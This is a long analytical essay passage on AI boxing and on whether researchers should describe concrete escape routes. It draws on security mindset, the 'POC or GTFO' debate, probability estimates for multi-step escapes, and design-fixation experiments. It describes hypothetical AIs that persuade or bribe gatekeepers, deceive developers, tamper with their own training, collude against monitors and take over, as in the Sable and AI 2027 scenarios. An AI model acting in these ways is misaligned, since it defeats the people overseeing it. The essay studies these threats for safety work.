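### Strategies that nobody could have listed

The calculation assumes that somebody could in principle write the weaknesses down. For some agents, even that may be too optimistic. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* discusses agents whose possible strategies we cannot all hold in our own minds, usually because the agents are smarter than we are. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this into a short proof. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of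 a superintelligence.

A general argument helps a researcher answer a sceptic who keeps asking exactly how a boxed AI would escape. Deep Blue's programmers could not have said which moves would win, but that was no reason to expect it to lose. People normally can't name the winning moves in advance when a player is better than they are.

The comparison with Deep Blue doesn't show that a boxed AI will get out, though. Someone who expected Deep Blue to beat a strong amateur could rely on its earlier games, and there is no comparable record for a superintelligence in a box. Even a perfect player cannot win from a hopeless position, and the sceptic and the researcher disagree about whether a boxed AI is in one. Yampolskiy's proof doesn't settle that disagreement, because it only rules out predicting every decision, and someone who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still list all the legal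 ones.

An agent doesn't have to be smarter than people to be unpredictable. Arbital adds that a less competent AI may search among options that people find hard to think about, and come up with strategies they did not expect.

Arbital also describes a strong form of uncontainability, in which the agent uses facts we don't know to make plans we would not recognise as good. Someone in the 11th century who was asked how to cool a house might suggest bringing in cold water from the river. If they were shown a sketch of an air conditioner, without a demonstration or explanation, they would not see that it cools anything, because it relies on two things they don't know about, electricity and the way a gas changes temperature under pressure.

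A correct example of an escape route might look like that sketch. The sceptic would not propose a patch, because he would not see anything to fix. A panel of experts ranking possible routes by how dangerous they looked could put this one last. Published lists will therefore lean towards routes that people find easy to understand, and a capable AI has no reason to favour those routes.

Still, strong uncontainability is a weak reason to withhold the escape routes people have found. A researcher who understands a route can supply the missing facts, just as anyone today could explain an air conditioner to a medieval listener. Strong uncontainability suggests that any list people make will be incomplete, but such a list can still be useful. Someone could also use the idea to excuse every example that fails. The air conditioner analogy shows why the lack of an example is weak evidence of safety,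 but it isn't evidence that any particular box will fail.

### Objections to the general argument

One reply is that people know some domains well enough to set limits on what any agent could do there. Arbital's example is tic-tac-toe, in which a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Yampolskiy quotes an example from chemistry, where we can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. He also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who both thought people could predict a good deal about a world with superintelligence. Nielsen suggested starting from what the laws of physics rule out.

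A designer could try to make a box more like tic-tac-toe, and Coral shows how the argument for such a box might go. Amber believes that nobody will guess a password because it is "too hard to guess", and Coral makes her replace this with two statements of fact. The first is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (a measure of unpredictability), so there are at least 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion, equally likely possibilities. The second is that no attacker can make more than a trillion tries in total. If both are true, the attacker has less than one chance in a thousand of guessing a given password, and Amber can show this without listing any guesses. Coral then asks what supports the second statement, and arrives at three limits that an engineer can check: at least one second between attempts, less than a month of trying, and fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together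 these allow just under 800 billion tries.

The equivalent for a boxed AI would be a limit on what it can send. Arbital's entry on the AI safety mindset suggests that a secure box, if one is possible at all, would look more like a system that can emit only 20 bits than one that talks to people. Twenty bits allow about a million different messages, compared with 10²⁴⁰⁰ for a single kilobyte of text. The entry presents even this design as uncertain, because a computer is a physical object and may affect its surroundings in ways that bypass the official channel. The same goes for the tic-tac-toe player. The cures and inventions that people want from a boxed AI also take far more than 20 bits to describe. A human would have to read those descriptions, and we understand human psychology much less well than chemistry. The reply therefore works best for boxes with such tight limits that few people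 would want to use them.

Amber also objects that Coral's two skills differ only in degree, because the hash seems to her just a cleverer idea than hiding a key. Coral concedes that real categories are often fuzzy, but still believes that different kinds of thinking produced the two ideas. She also admits that the division is Yudkowsky's own. Schneier thought that anyone could exercise the security mindset by trying to see things as an attacker does, and commenters under the Princeton post argued that good engineers in every field already think this way.

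Amber is probably right, but the calculation still holds, because a fix may close one weakness or 90 without there being a sharp line between narrow and broad fixes. Amber's point does weaken the advice to avoid examples. If the skills lie on a continuum, an engineer who starts by patching named flaws may gradually learn to make broader repairs. A commenter on the post about unblocked strategies said that people who patch chatbots often know the system well enough to write a "semi-general" patch. Anthropic, an AI company, says that researchers who fix alignment failures check that each fix also works on cases unlike the ones they started from. A fix that passes this check is more than a narrow patch, even if a single example prompted it.

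Other critics defend even narrow patches. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008), a reply to Ranum, calls finding and fixing holes essential. Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger whom Alexander quotes, compares AI alignment to aviation safety. He writes that nobody has a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash, but if metal fatigue in an engine brings one down, regulators require inspections, and flying becomes safer over time.

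Alexander replies by asking whether this would work on Decker. He imagines Decker enslaved by slow-witted demons who beat him whenever he tries to escape. Eventually Decker stops trying, and the demons conclude they have solved the problem. They plan to make a million copies of him, give them super-strength, and deal with any new trouble as it arises. The story works because Decker understands what the demons are doing and can wait, whereas an aeroplane cannot deliberately pass inspections in order to crash later.

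The story assumes an AI that wants to get out, and critics of Yudkowsky have objected to that assumption elsewhere. A commenter on Arbital's entry said that Yudkowsky often applies security thinking where there is no intelligent adversary yet, and that how much caution is worthwhile depends on what people have to give up for it. The first objection has less force here, because people build a box in case the AI turns out to be an adversary, but the point about caution still applies. Patching also works only if people survive and notice the failures. They did in the tests of 2026, but they might not with a much more capable system.

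Yudkowsky leaves room for lists. In the sequel, Coral says that someone building a simple internet-connected system can do tolerably well by looking up the standard defences and using software that professionals have already checked. She applies the phrase "almost impossibly dangerous territory" to new and complicated systems for which no standard practice exists. A box's operating system and network settings are familiar technology, and a designer would be foolish to ignore their decades of recorded failures. But the AI inside is unfamiliar, and that is where a list of known routes is most likely to resemble the 20 out of 100.

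### Examples that expose an assumption

Yudkowsky's dialogue warns against thinking in particular attacks but uses many of them, and he seems to have had little choice. Coral says early on that if a handful of platitudes could teach people to write secure software, "the Internet would look very different". General statements alone evidently don't teach the skill, so Coral keeps returning to password files and misdirected email.

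Coral uses these examples differently from the sceptic. She mentions OpenBSD, a project to build a secure operating system, whose developers treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. An ordinary paranoid who sees a crash asks whether an attacker could use it to steal data, and if nobody can show how, moves on to something more urgent. Someone with security mindset reasons that the system was not supposed to crash, so some of their beliefs about the code are false, and they don't know what else it might do. Fixing the crash does not restore those beliefs. Yudkowsky had used the Java flaw in the same way in 1998.

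The researcher could have done this with her gatekeeper example by first asking the sceptic why he thought the box was safe. Suppose he answered that the gatekeeper would open it only for good reasons. Her example, that the AI might persuade the gatekeeper, would then count against his stated reason. Adding a second gatekeeper would be an odd response, because it relies on the same assumption about two people instead of one. A better response would be to ensure that nobody who talks to the AI can release it. This would not make the box safe either, since the person who talks to the AI could pass its arguments on to someone who can release it, but the researcher and the sceptic would now be discussing what the design depends on.

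Used this way, an example mostly avoids the patching objection, because it only has to refute one assumption, not cover every escape route. It also needs less detail than a patch, since the sceptic only has to know that a software flaw got past people who thought they had excluded flaws of that kind, while an engineer has to know where the flaw is to fix it.

A listener may still hear an example meant to expose an assumption as an attack to block. In a dialogue Yudkowsky invented, Coral explains that the computer should not store passwords at all, and Amber answers, "Ah, like encrypting the password file!" An invented exchange can't show how often real listeners do this, so experiments on fixation are better evidence. The example also has to be true. If a sceptic doubts that the AI could persuade anyone, an example that relies on persuasion doesn't refute him, and he can reasonably ask the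 researcher for a working demonstration.

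## The case for describing concrete routes

A sceptic who asks for a working demonstration is applying an old hackers' rule, "POC or GTFO". POC stands for proof of concept, a working example that proves a weakness is real, and GTFO is a rude way of telling someone to leave. lc (2023), a LessWrong user, defended the rule in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, an essay for people who worry about AI. Hackers who follow the rule give someone no credit for even a good argument that a product has a flaw until that person has broken the product, or at least a toy program with the same flaw.

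lc thinks computer security needs this rule because the field otherwise rewards exaggeration. People remember a warning that came true and forget one that didn't. Someone who correctly says that a flaw is harmless gets no credit either, because in hindsight it seems obvious. So anyone who wants a reputation for foresight should list everything that could possibly go wrong. Frightening predictions also raise the pay of security researchers, and the field attracts people who already believe that most security is bad. lc did not accuse alignment researchers of inflating their estimates for money, and found the ones they had met "extraordinarily sincere". But sincere people can still exaggerate if they only hear about the warnings that came true.

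lc also argues that convincing attacks are too easy to invent. A beginner can write one that an ordinary security-aware engineer will believe, and then discover that it only "almost" works, usually because the defenders had already thought about it. lc borrows a chess term for this, "seeing ghosts". A player who can't analyse a complicated position imagines attacks that aren't there, and loses while worrying about them.

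The essay tells an invented story about a network program in the 1980s. A partygoer with a vague idea of memory errors warns the program's developer that its language makes such errors easy to make. The developer asks what an attack would look like, the partygoer guesses, and they agree on a fix for that attack. But the partygoer has misunderstood how the computer arranges its memory, so the fix guards against something that normally can't happen. Years later, most of the internet goes down. lc then retells the story with a developer who refuses to discuss the problem until there is a working example. The partygoer spends eight weeks building one, realises that the original idea was wrong, and comes back with a real flaw worse than either of them expected.

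In the retelling, the internet still goes down, because a cleverer attacker gets around the new fix. A proof of concept therefore doesn't answer the objection that people will patch the example and stop there, but it does make them more likely to patch a real vulnerability. The researcher and the sceptic who argued about gatekeepers were both guessing, since neither had tested whether persuasion would work or whether a second gatekeeper would help.

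### What other people can do with a description

Outsiders can check a working demonstration. JKU Linz's *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a university post written from a defender's point of view, applies this to AI programs that look for software flaws. These programs will sometimes report flaws that don't exist, but then the proof of concept fails and nobody is less secure. The claim that a clever AI would find some way to escape has no comparable test.

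A demonstration also helps people judge how much a flaw matters. Rowhammer, a weakness in computer memory chips, sounded alarming when researchers announced it. One forum commenter recalled that security people did not panic, because the demonstrations were very hard to pull off and often made the machine difficult to use while they ran. People can rank dangers from a description alone, though less reliably. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three areas that worried them most from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Overreliance and unsafe use came eighth on this measure but twentieth when experts in the relevant fields rated severity. Such disagreements are useful to anyone with a limited safety budget, and they can arise only after somebody has named the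 risks.

Even general rules about security depend on a record of particular failures. In a LessWrong argument over lc's essay, one commenter said that developers at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, treat crashes much as OpenBSD's developers do. Another replied that Mozilla can do this because hackers have already built tens of thousands of serious attacks from very similar flaws. Alignment researchers had no such shared record until the escapes of 2026 gave them the start of one, and they can learn from those escapes only if someone writes down what happened.

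One commenter under lc's essay pointed out that listing only fully worked attacks will leave out some real threats, though a list of speculations will include some that aren't real. The same commenter thought it unsurprising that eight weeks of work had produced a better answer than five minutes at a party. The reply was that someone who already understands the problem doesn't need eight weeks, because people spend most of that time discovering that they don't understand it.

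Another worry was that hardly anybody could meet the standard. One commenter guessed that perhaps a thousand people, nearly all of them at AI companies, had the models and equipment to build a serious demonstration. The reply noted that others could still demonstrate many suspected problems on small public models. A sceptic may doubt that results from a small model apply to a large one. Nobody should want a working demonstration of a superintelligence escaping, and the commenter who pointed this out suggested softening the rule to "POC || admit you're unsure".

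The softer version seems right, because a strict one would sometimes make people wait too long. Another forum user noted that cryptographers were worrying about quantum computers in 2006, when the best demonstration was a machine that could work out that 15 is 3 times 5. They could prepare without a full demonstration because they had a mathematical account of what a larger machine could do, detailed enough for other people to check. Most warnings about boxed AI lack that detail. A working attack would also carry more risk than a description. Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues report in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* (2026) that proofs of concept can become real attacks within minutes of disclosure.

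### Why few people write scenarios

In an online thread for beginners' questions about AI safety, one reader found it remarkable how little the people most worried about AI had said about how it would destroy the world. The reader wondered if they were holding back because of information hazards, the risks of spreading true information. Someone else agreed and had the same complaint about AI's supposed benefits, which seemed "a bit hand-wavy". A third person wrote that convincing people requires a realistic scenario, and could not see how describing one would be hazardous unless a human could carry it out.

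The people who answered had different reasons for holding back. One was partly worried about information hazards but mostly hadn't got around to it, having started a story two years earlier and never finished. Another said they would not share the plans they had in mind because humans could carry them out. A third thought the method hardly matters, since an AI that is smarter than all of humanity and wants to kill everyone is a disaster whatever it does. They added that a specific story might lead readers to think that fixing one thing would make them safe. In another thread, a person who was withholding "a few very specific" scenarios admitted that the lack of detail made the discussion less persuasive.

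Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has written about how AI could go badly wrong, once offered some guesses about why others write so few concrete stories about it. He suggested that anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so people prefer vaguer stories that are more likely to be true. It also isn't clear what anyone would do with the story. Writing one is slow and difficult, and any version finished in a reasonable time will contain an error that a reader with the right background can spot. He thought this was demoralising, especially if the author expects other people to use the error against their whole view. He added that many of the people most interested in the future expect AI to improve so fast that there isn't much story to tell.

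Most of these reasons explain why an individual might not bother to describe scenarios, but they don't show that more scenarios would leave readers worse off. If these reasons are typical, researchers who stay silent often just haven't finished the work, and sceptics are mistaking that for evasion.

Even a wrong detail can be useful. In the beginners' thread, someone mentioned Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI might use nanobots, microscopic machines that nobody has yet invented. A computational physicist called this a terrible plan because developing them would take a huge amount of experimenting and might not be possible at all. Another participant agreed that nanobots might be impossible, but argued that if human scientists would need 50 years to develop them, a superintelligence working a hundred times faster would need six months, and one working ten times faster would need five years.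 The two never agreed, but they did get to the question of whether the slow part is running the experiments or deciding which ones to run, which evidence could help answer.

### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Detail can also mislead readers. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion made the break easier to imagine, but that can't be right, since any year with both events is also a year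 with the break.

An escape story has the same problem. Suppose it has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have succeeded (these numbers, like the ones that follow, are invented). The chance that all five succeed is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. A reader who finds each step more likely than not may believe the whole story, even though it probably won't happen. If the writer adds a sixth step at 60% to make the story more lifelike, the chance falls to 4.7%.

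So the sceptic is right to doubt any particular story, but can doubt every one and still think that the box will probably fail. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with five steps that each have a 60% chance of succeeding. Any one route has about an 8% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.6⁵)¹⁰, or 55%. If the sceptic rules out one route, the chance is still 52%.

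Real routes are unlikely to be that independent. Suppose all ten begin with the same step, in which the AI decides to deceive its developers, and each then has four steps of its own, with every step again at 60%. The chance that at least one route works is now 0.6 × (1 − (1 − 0.6⁴)¹⁰), or 45%. Refuting a step that belongs to only one route lowers this to 43%. Refuting the shared step lowers it to zero, and halving the probability of that step halves the total. A sceptic should therefore look for the step that the routes share, and a researcher who lists routes could help by pointing it out.

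The 60% figure for each step also needs checking. If the researcher has overestimated it and the true figure is 30%, a single five-step route has a 0.24% chance of working, and the chance that at least one of ten independent routes works is 2.4%. Doubling the figure for every step raises that chance to 55%. This is a strong argument for testing the steps one at a time, as lc would want.

The calculation can also underestimate the chance of escape. It assumes that the AI gives up when a step fails, but a capable one might try something else. If there are two independent ways to complete each step, each with a 60% chance of working, the step succeeds 84% of the time, and a single five-step route succeeds 42% of the time instead of 7.8%.

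### Two scenarios from 2025

People have at last started to write detailed scenarios, and two of the best known appeared in 2025. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways that AI could turn out badly, summarises and criticises both. In Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable wants to escape, influences its own training so that it keeps that desire, and eventually gets copies of itself out. It then causes a pandemic so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources, which it uses to take over. In *AI 2027*, a company builds a series of AI models, each helping to build and align the next. The models become more powerful and less trustworthy, until the fourth secretly ensures that the fifth is even further from what its developers wanted.

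According to a reader's walkthrough, *AI 2027* presents its story as a "best guess" and doesn't recommend either of its two endings. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold, and on feedback from more than 100 people. A best guess with so many steps can be more likely than any other single story its authors could write and still be very unlikely to come true. If 2027 passes without most of these events, that will be evidence against the dates, but much weaker evidence about whether developers can lose control of their AI systems.

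The book depends less on its story, because Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in general terms that nobody could control a superintelligence. A mistake in Sable's plan would not refute that argument. But they could also drop the story whenever someone found a flaw in it, which is what sceptics complain about.

The essay describes *AI 2027* as much more realistic than the story of Sable because *AI 2027* relies less on a sudden jump in what AI can do. Removing an improbable step makes a story more probable, even if the story also gets longer. This is a better explanation than the conjunction fallacy, which could also make *AI 2027* seem more realistic because it describes its labs and security agencies at length.

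Its main criticism applies to both scenarios. When current models misbehave, the essay argues, the failure is usually related to the task. A model may follow the letter of an instruction but miss the point, or break an obvious rule to finish. It does not pretend to work on the task while pursuing something unrelated. The essay calls this pattern "bounded misalignment", and if it continues to hold, developers can use AI systems to monitor each other. Each added monitor then makes it more likely that one will catch a problem, whereas any number of monitors would be useless if they were all colluding.

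Both stories share this step from the calculation. Each needs an AI that deceives people to pursue its own aims, so evidence against that step counts against both. The essay's author thinks scheming could still emerge in more capable models, but expects some warning signs first. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack are some evidence against the idea that AI systems won't collude, though colluding during a test is not the same as hiding a long-term plan. Readers can at least argue about this because the scenarios specify what the AI does and when.

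### Whether scenarios change minds

People who want more scenarios usually assume that vague warnings don't persuade anyone. Such warnings do irritate some experts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in a survey on AI risk and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it dwelt on extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took this as either a blunder or an attempt to use fear to market the company.

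The general public seems less bothered by the lack of a concrete mechanism. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* notes that 59% of Americans in an earlier survey agreed with a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, which gives no mechanism. Among those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 8.8% thought that AI would remain under our control. A concrete account of how a box fails might persuade the 8.8%, but it wouldn't persuade people who thought that other problems were more urgent.

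Arguments without a story don't move people much either. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans. They estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. In the main round 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3%. One of the eleven, a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music, did about as well as several of the serious ones. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. In an earlier round that paired each argument with counterarguments, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

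The most direct comparison of a scenario with an argument comes from Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Field randomly gave each of them one of four texts to read:

- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, as a vivid near-future scenario
- a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher
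- an older warning about other technologies by Bill Joy
- a news article about AI that did not mention extinction

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant difference between the texts. Readers rated Russell's argument the most plausible. One participant complained that their text contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

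That result is disappointing for anyone who hopes scenarios will persuade experts, but the study was too small to settle the question. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they divided evenly. Comparing final answers between groups that small would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on a five-point scale, which is a large effect to expect from a few minutes of reading.

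*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments that compared different kinds of story. Some participants wrote a story about their own lives with the help of an AI system that knew something about their circumstances. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants read a story by an expert, or used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

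The danger felt closer to people who wrote about themselves than to people who read the expert's story. The difference on a measure of closeness was 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). Opinions about policy shifted less consistently, by 0.54 standard deviations on satellites but only 0.16 on science funding, where the difference from irrelevant writing was too small to distinguish from chance. The effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject. The expert's text was also a story, so the experiments are better evidence about the effect of making a story personal than about how stories compare with abstract arguments.

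*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a similar comparison about AI. The researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short text about a risk such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots, which either followed one victim or described the problem with statistics. Every version raised concern, but the versions with a victim raised it more, by a small but statistically significant amount (p = 0.016). One reader warned in the study's discussion that making stories too specific seems to backfire, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to persuade people with a detailed escape route.

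Giving a date, which is also a concrete detail, doesn't seem to make people more alarmed. In a randomised survey from March 2024, described by UC Merced, people who read that human-level AI was a few years away were not significantly more worried about their jobs than people who read that it was distant.

Newcomers may be easier to persuade than experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Soares about his book. Among the 89 who answered before and after, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among those who had heard a little about the subject and fell by 4 among the ten who called themselves experts, though only two of them changed their answer. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and Soares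 was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The event also mixed general argument with questions and objections, so the results don't show what a scenario would have added.

Real incidents may be more persuasive than invented ones. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members reacted moment by moment to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, and worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. The August script instead told the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says they stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible. But Engagious had no control group and also rewrote other parts of the script, adding an admission that the danger sounds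 like science fiction, so it can't tell how much of the change in reactions came from the incident.

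## Whether examples narrow what people think of

An example of escape can persuade a sceptic and still make him worse at spotting the next weakness. Much of the case for withholding examples rests on that fear. Psychologists have tested whether examples narrow people's thinking, but they asked people to design coffee cups and imaginary animals, so the results apply to boxed AI only by analogy. They are still better evidence than anyone's impression of how sceptics behave.

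### Coffee cups and imaginary creatures

In 1991 Jansson and Smith asked engineering students and practising mechanical engineers to design everyday objects, including a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Some received only the written problem. According to *Design fixation*, a later paper on the effect, others also received a drawing of a possible solution, on the pretext that it showed the format the researchers wanted. *Where next for fixation* (2017) traces the term "design fixation" to these experiments.

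People who saw the drawing were more likely to reproduce its features, even the unsuitable ones. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports that experienced designers did this too. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) report in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* that people copied a feature even after the researchers told them not to use it. The example measuring cup also lacked an overflow device, and people who had seen it tended to leave one out of their own designs. A box designer should worry about this result most, because an engineer who has read an escape story with no misconfigured network in it may forget to check the network.

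Smith and colleagues thought the cup designers might have copied the drawing because it already solved their problem, and it is hard to think of a second solution once you have one. So they chose a task with no problem to solve. They gave 94 psychology students 20 minutes to draw as many new creatures as they could for an uninhabited planet like Earth, and another 20 minutes to draw new toys. About half the students first spent 90 seconds looking at three examples. The example creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail, and the example toys all involved a ball, electronics and a lot of physical activity.

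Students who had seen the example creatures gave tails to 37% of their own, on average, compared with 15% for the other students. The averages across all three features were 24% and 11% for creatures, and 35% and 22% for toys. But students in both groups drew about three creatures and three toys each, so the examples changed what they drew without reducing how much they drew. Even the students who had just seen three tails drew more than 60% of their creatures without one.

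In a second experiment with 91 students, some waited 23 minutes between seeing the examples and drawing. For creatures, the gap between students who had seen examples and those who hadn't was 23 percentage points without the wait and 16 points with it, a decline too small to distinguish from chance.

The third experiment tested whether the students were copying because they thought they were supposed to. Smith and colleagues divided 80 students into four equal groups, and scored the creatures for the same three features:

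| What the students received | Average share of creatures with each feature |
|---|---|
| No examples | 16% |
| Examples only | 25% |
| Examples, and a request to be as different from them as possible | 33% |
| Examples, and a request to produce similar ideas | 44% |

If the students had already been trying to conform, asking them to conform should have made little difference, and asking them to be different should have reduced the copying. Neither happened, so Smith and colleagues concluded that people copy unintentionally because the examples are fresh in their memory. With 20 students per group, however, the difference between the first two rows was only marginally significant. Most of the evidence that examples alone have an effect therefore comes from the first two experiments, although Marsh and colleagues found the same copying in three more (*How examples may (and may not) constrain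 creativity*, 1996).

### Why a hint can get in the way

Smith and colleagues compare this with a quirk of memory. If people learn a list of words and someone then reads out a few of them as a hint, they remember fewer of the others than they would with no hint. The usual explanation is that the words they just heard compete with the ones they are trying to recall.

Something similar happens in a word puzzle where people look for one word that goes with "apple", "house" and "family". The answer is "tree". People do worse if they have recently studied the pairs "apple pie", "housewarming" and "family secret", because those endings come to mind first. If finding weaknesses works the same way, a researcher who reminds an engineer of two weaknesses could make it harder for him to recall a third he already knew.

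Puzzles and word lists have correct answers, though, whereas a person searching for weaknesses in a box does not know how many there are. The experiments with creatures are closer to that search, but Smith and colleagues counted features, not kinds of creature. A student could have drawn a fish, a bird and an insect, all with tails, and scored badly despite having three different ideas. The count therefore doesn't show whether examples make people miss whole kinds of weakness, which is the fear about describing escape routes.

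In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999) showed participants examples whose features all related to hostility. The participants' own creations contained hostile features that were not in any of the examples, so they had picked up the theme as well as the details. By the same process, someone who hears that an AI might bribe its gatekeeper could come up with flattery and blackmail. These would be new ideas, and he might feel that he was thinking broadly, but every escape he thought of would still depend on manipulating the gatekeeper.

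Even if the researcher withholds the example, the listener may already have another in mind. In an earlier study by Ward, also about creatures from other planets, people who said they had started from a particular animal on Earth were less inventive than people who hadn't. Smith and colleagues caution that this may be because less creative people are more likely to start from a known animal. But most people who discuss boxed AI have presumably come across an escape story, if only in a film. Without the researcher's example, the listener may think about that story, which the researcher did not choose and cannot correct.

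### Whether a warning helps

Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993), in *Fixation Effects*, describe early attempts to repeat Jansson and Smith's result as "largely unsuccessful". They report that what looked like fixation was sometimes closely related to how familiar people already were with existing designs, and suggest that designers fixate when an example overlaps with their own expertise. If so, people with no training in design should hardly fixate at all.

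*The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving* (Chrysikou and Weisberg, 2003) tested this on 89 undergraduates who were not designers. The students thought aloud as they drew designs for the bicycle rack and the coffee cup. One group received only the problem. A second also received a flawed example with a description of its elements. A third received the flawed example and an instruction to avoid its flaws. The researchers scored every design on five measures, including how closely it resembled the example and whether it repeated the flaws they had pointed out.

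The second group fixated despite their lack of expertise, while the last group did not fixate. *Following the wrong footsteps* (Chrysikou and Weisberg, 2005) also reports an experiment in which 60 people worked silently, in case thinking aloud had affected the results. The instruction to avoid the example's faults again reduced fixation. Its wording apparently mattered, since describing the faults without telling people to avoid them was not enough to stop them from copying the example.

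This conflicts with the earlier studies, in which people kept copying after the researchers told them not to. Smith and colleagues gave only a general instruction to be different, which may be harder to follow than one that names the faults. But Jansson and Smith did name the feature to avoid, and people used it anyway. *Inspiration and fixation* reviewed 25 experiments with broadly similar designs and found that researchers had varied 14 things and got widely different results, so one kind of warning is unlikely to work every time.

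A researcher who gives an example can still add a warning in a few seconds, such as "It might persuade the gatekeeper, but set that aside and look for weaknesses that don't involve a person." The experiments on warnings measured whether people stopped copying, and people can avoid one idea without thinking of several others. But the second half of this warning at least gives the listener a place to look.

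Other details of these studies limit how far they apply to an argument about AI. Jansson and Smith used drawings, while people nearly always describe escape routes in words. This difference doesn't seem to matter much, because *Give design a break* reports that industrial design students fixated on written descriptions of a solution as well as on pictures. Profession may matter more. According to Chrysikou, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Differences in Categorization Learning Can Predict Fixation to Examples*, mechanical engineers often fixate, while product designers are less susceptible. Security engineers might resemble either group, because their job rewards them for imagining unusual attacks but also teaches them many familiar ones.

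### When an example helps

*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies and found that people who had seen examples produced more ideas related to them and fewer categories of idea. This is the best evidence that the fear that describing escape routes will narrow people's thinking is justified, because it concerns the range of people's ideas and not just whether they repeat one feature, such as a tail.

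But the ideas people did produce were more novel, and they tended to be better the more people copied from the examples. Sio and colleagues think people search one part of a problem in depth when they have an example, and move between different parts when they don't. The benefits were larger when people saw fewer examples and when the examples were less common, and a single uncommon example helped most.

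Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the job. Someone reviewing a whole box for the first time needs range, because an AI could escape through a single kind of weakness that the reviewer overlooked. Depth is more useful to someone examining the software that isolates the box, so an example of an unusual software flaw might suit them well. Persuading the gatekeeper is the most familiar escape route, so on these results it is a poor example to give either reviewer.

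A team can recover some of the lost range by giving each member a different example. Suppose five reviewers work without examples and all think of the same six kinds of weakness. Five others each receive a different uncommon example and think of only four kinds, two obvious ones they all share and two close to their own example. Together, the second team thinks of 2 + 5 × 2 = 12 kinds, although each member thinks of fewer than anyone on the first team. These numbers are invented and exaggerate the contrast, since real reviewers without examples wouldn't all have identical ideas. But an experiment that scores people one at a time would miss this effect, which matters because companies normally have more than one person review a design.

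Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of examples on creative design*, proposed that one type of example restricts people and another stimulates them. That would explain some of the conflicting results, and it fits the finding about uncommon examples. It would also mean that the question of whether examples narrow thought has no general answer, because the effect would depend on which example a speaker chose.

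A designer who asks an AI model for possible escape routes also sees examples before thinking of their own. *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation*, which reports an experiment on people developing ideas with an AI, treats fixation as a set of constraints that depend on an example's timing, form and specificity. If timing matters, the designer should probably write down their own ideas before asking. The model's first suggestions are also likely to be common unless the designer asks for unusual ones. Both points are guesses based on research on other kinds of example.

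### How missing causes distort an estimate

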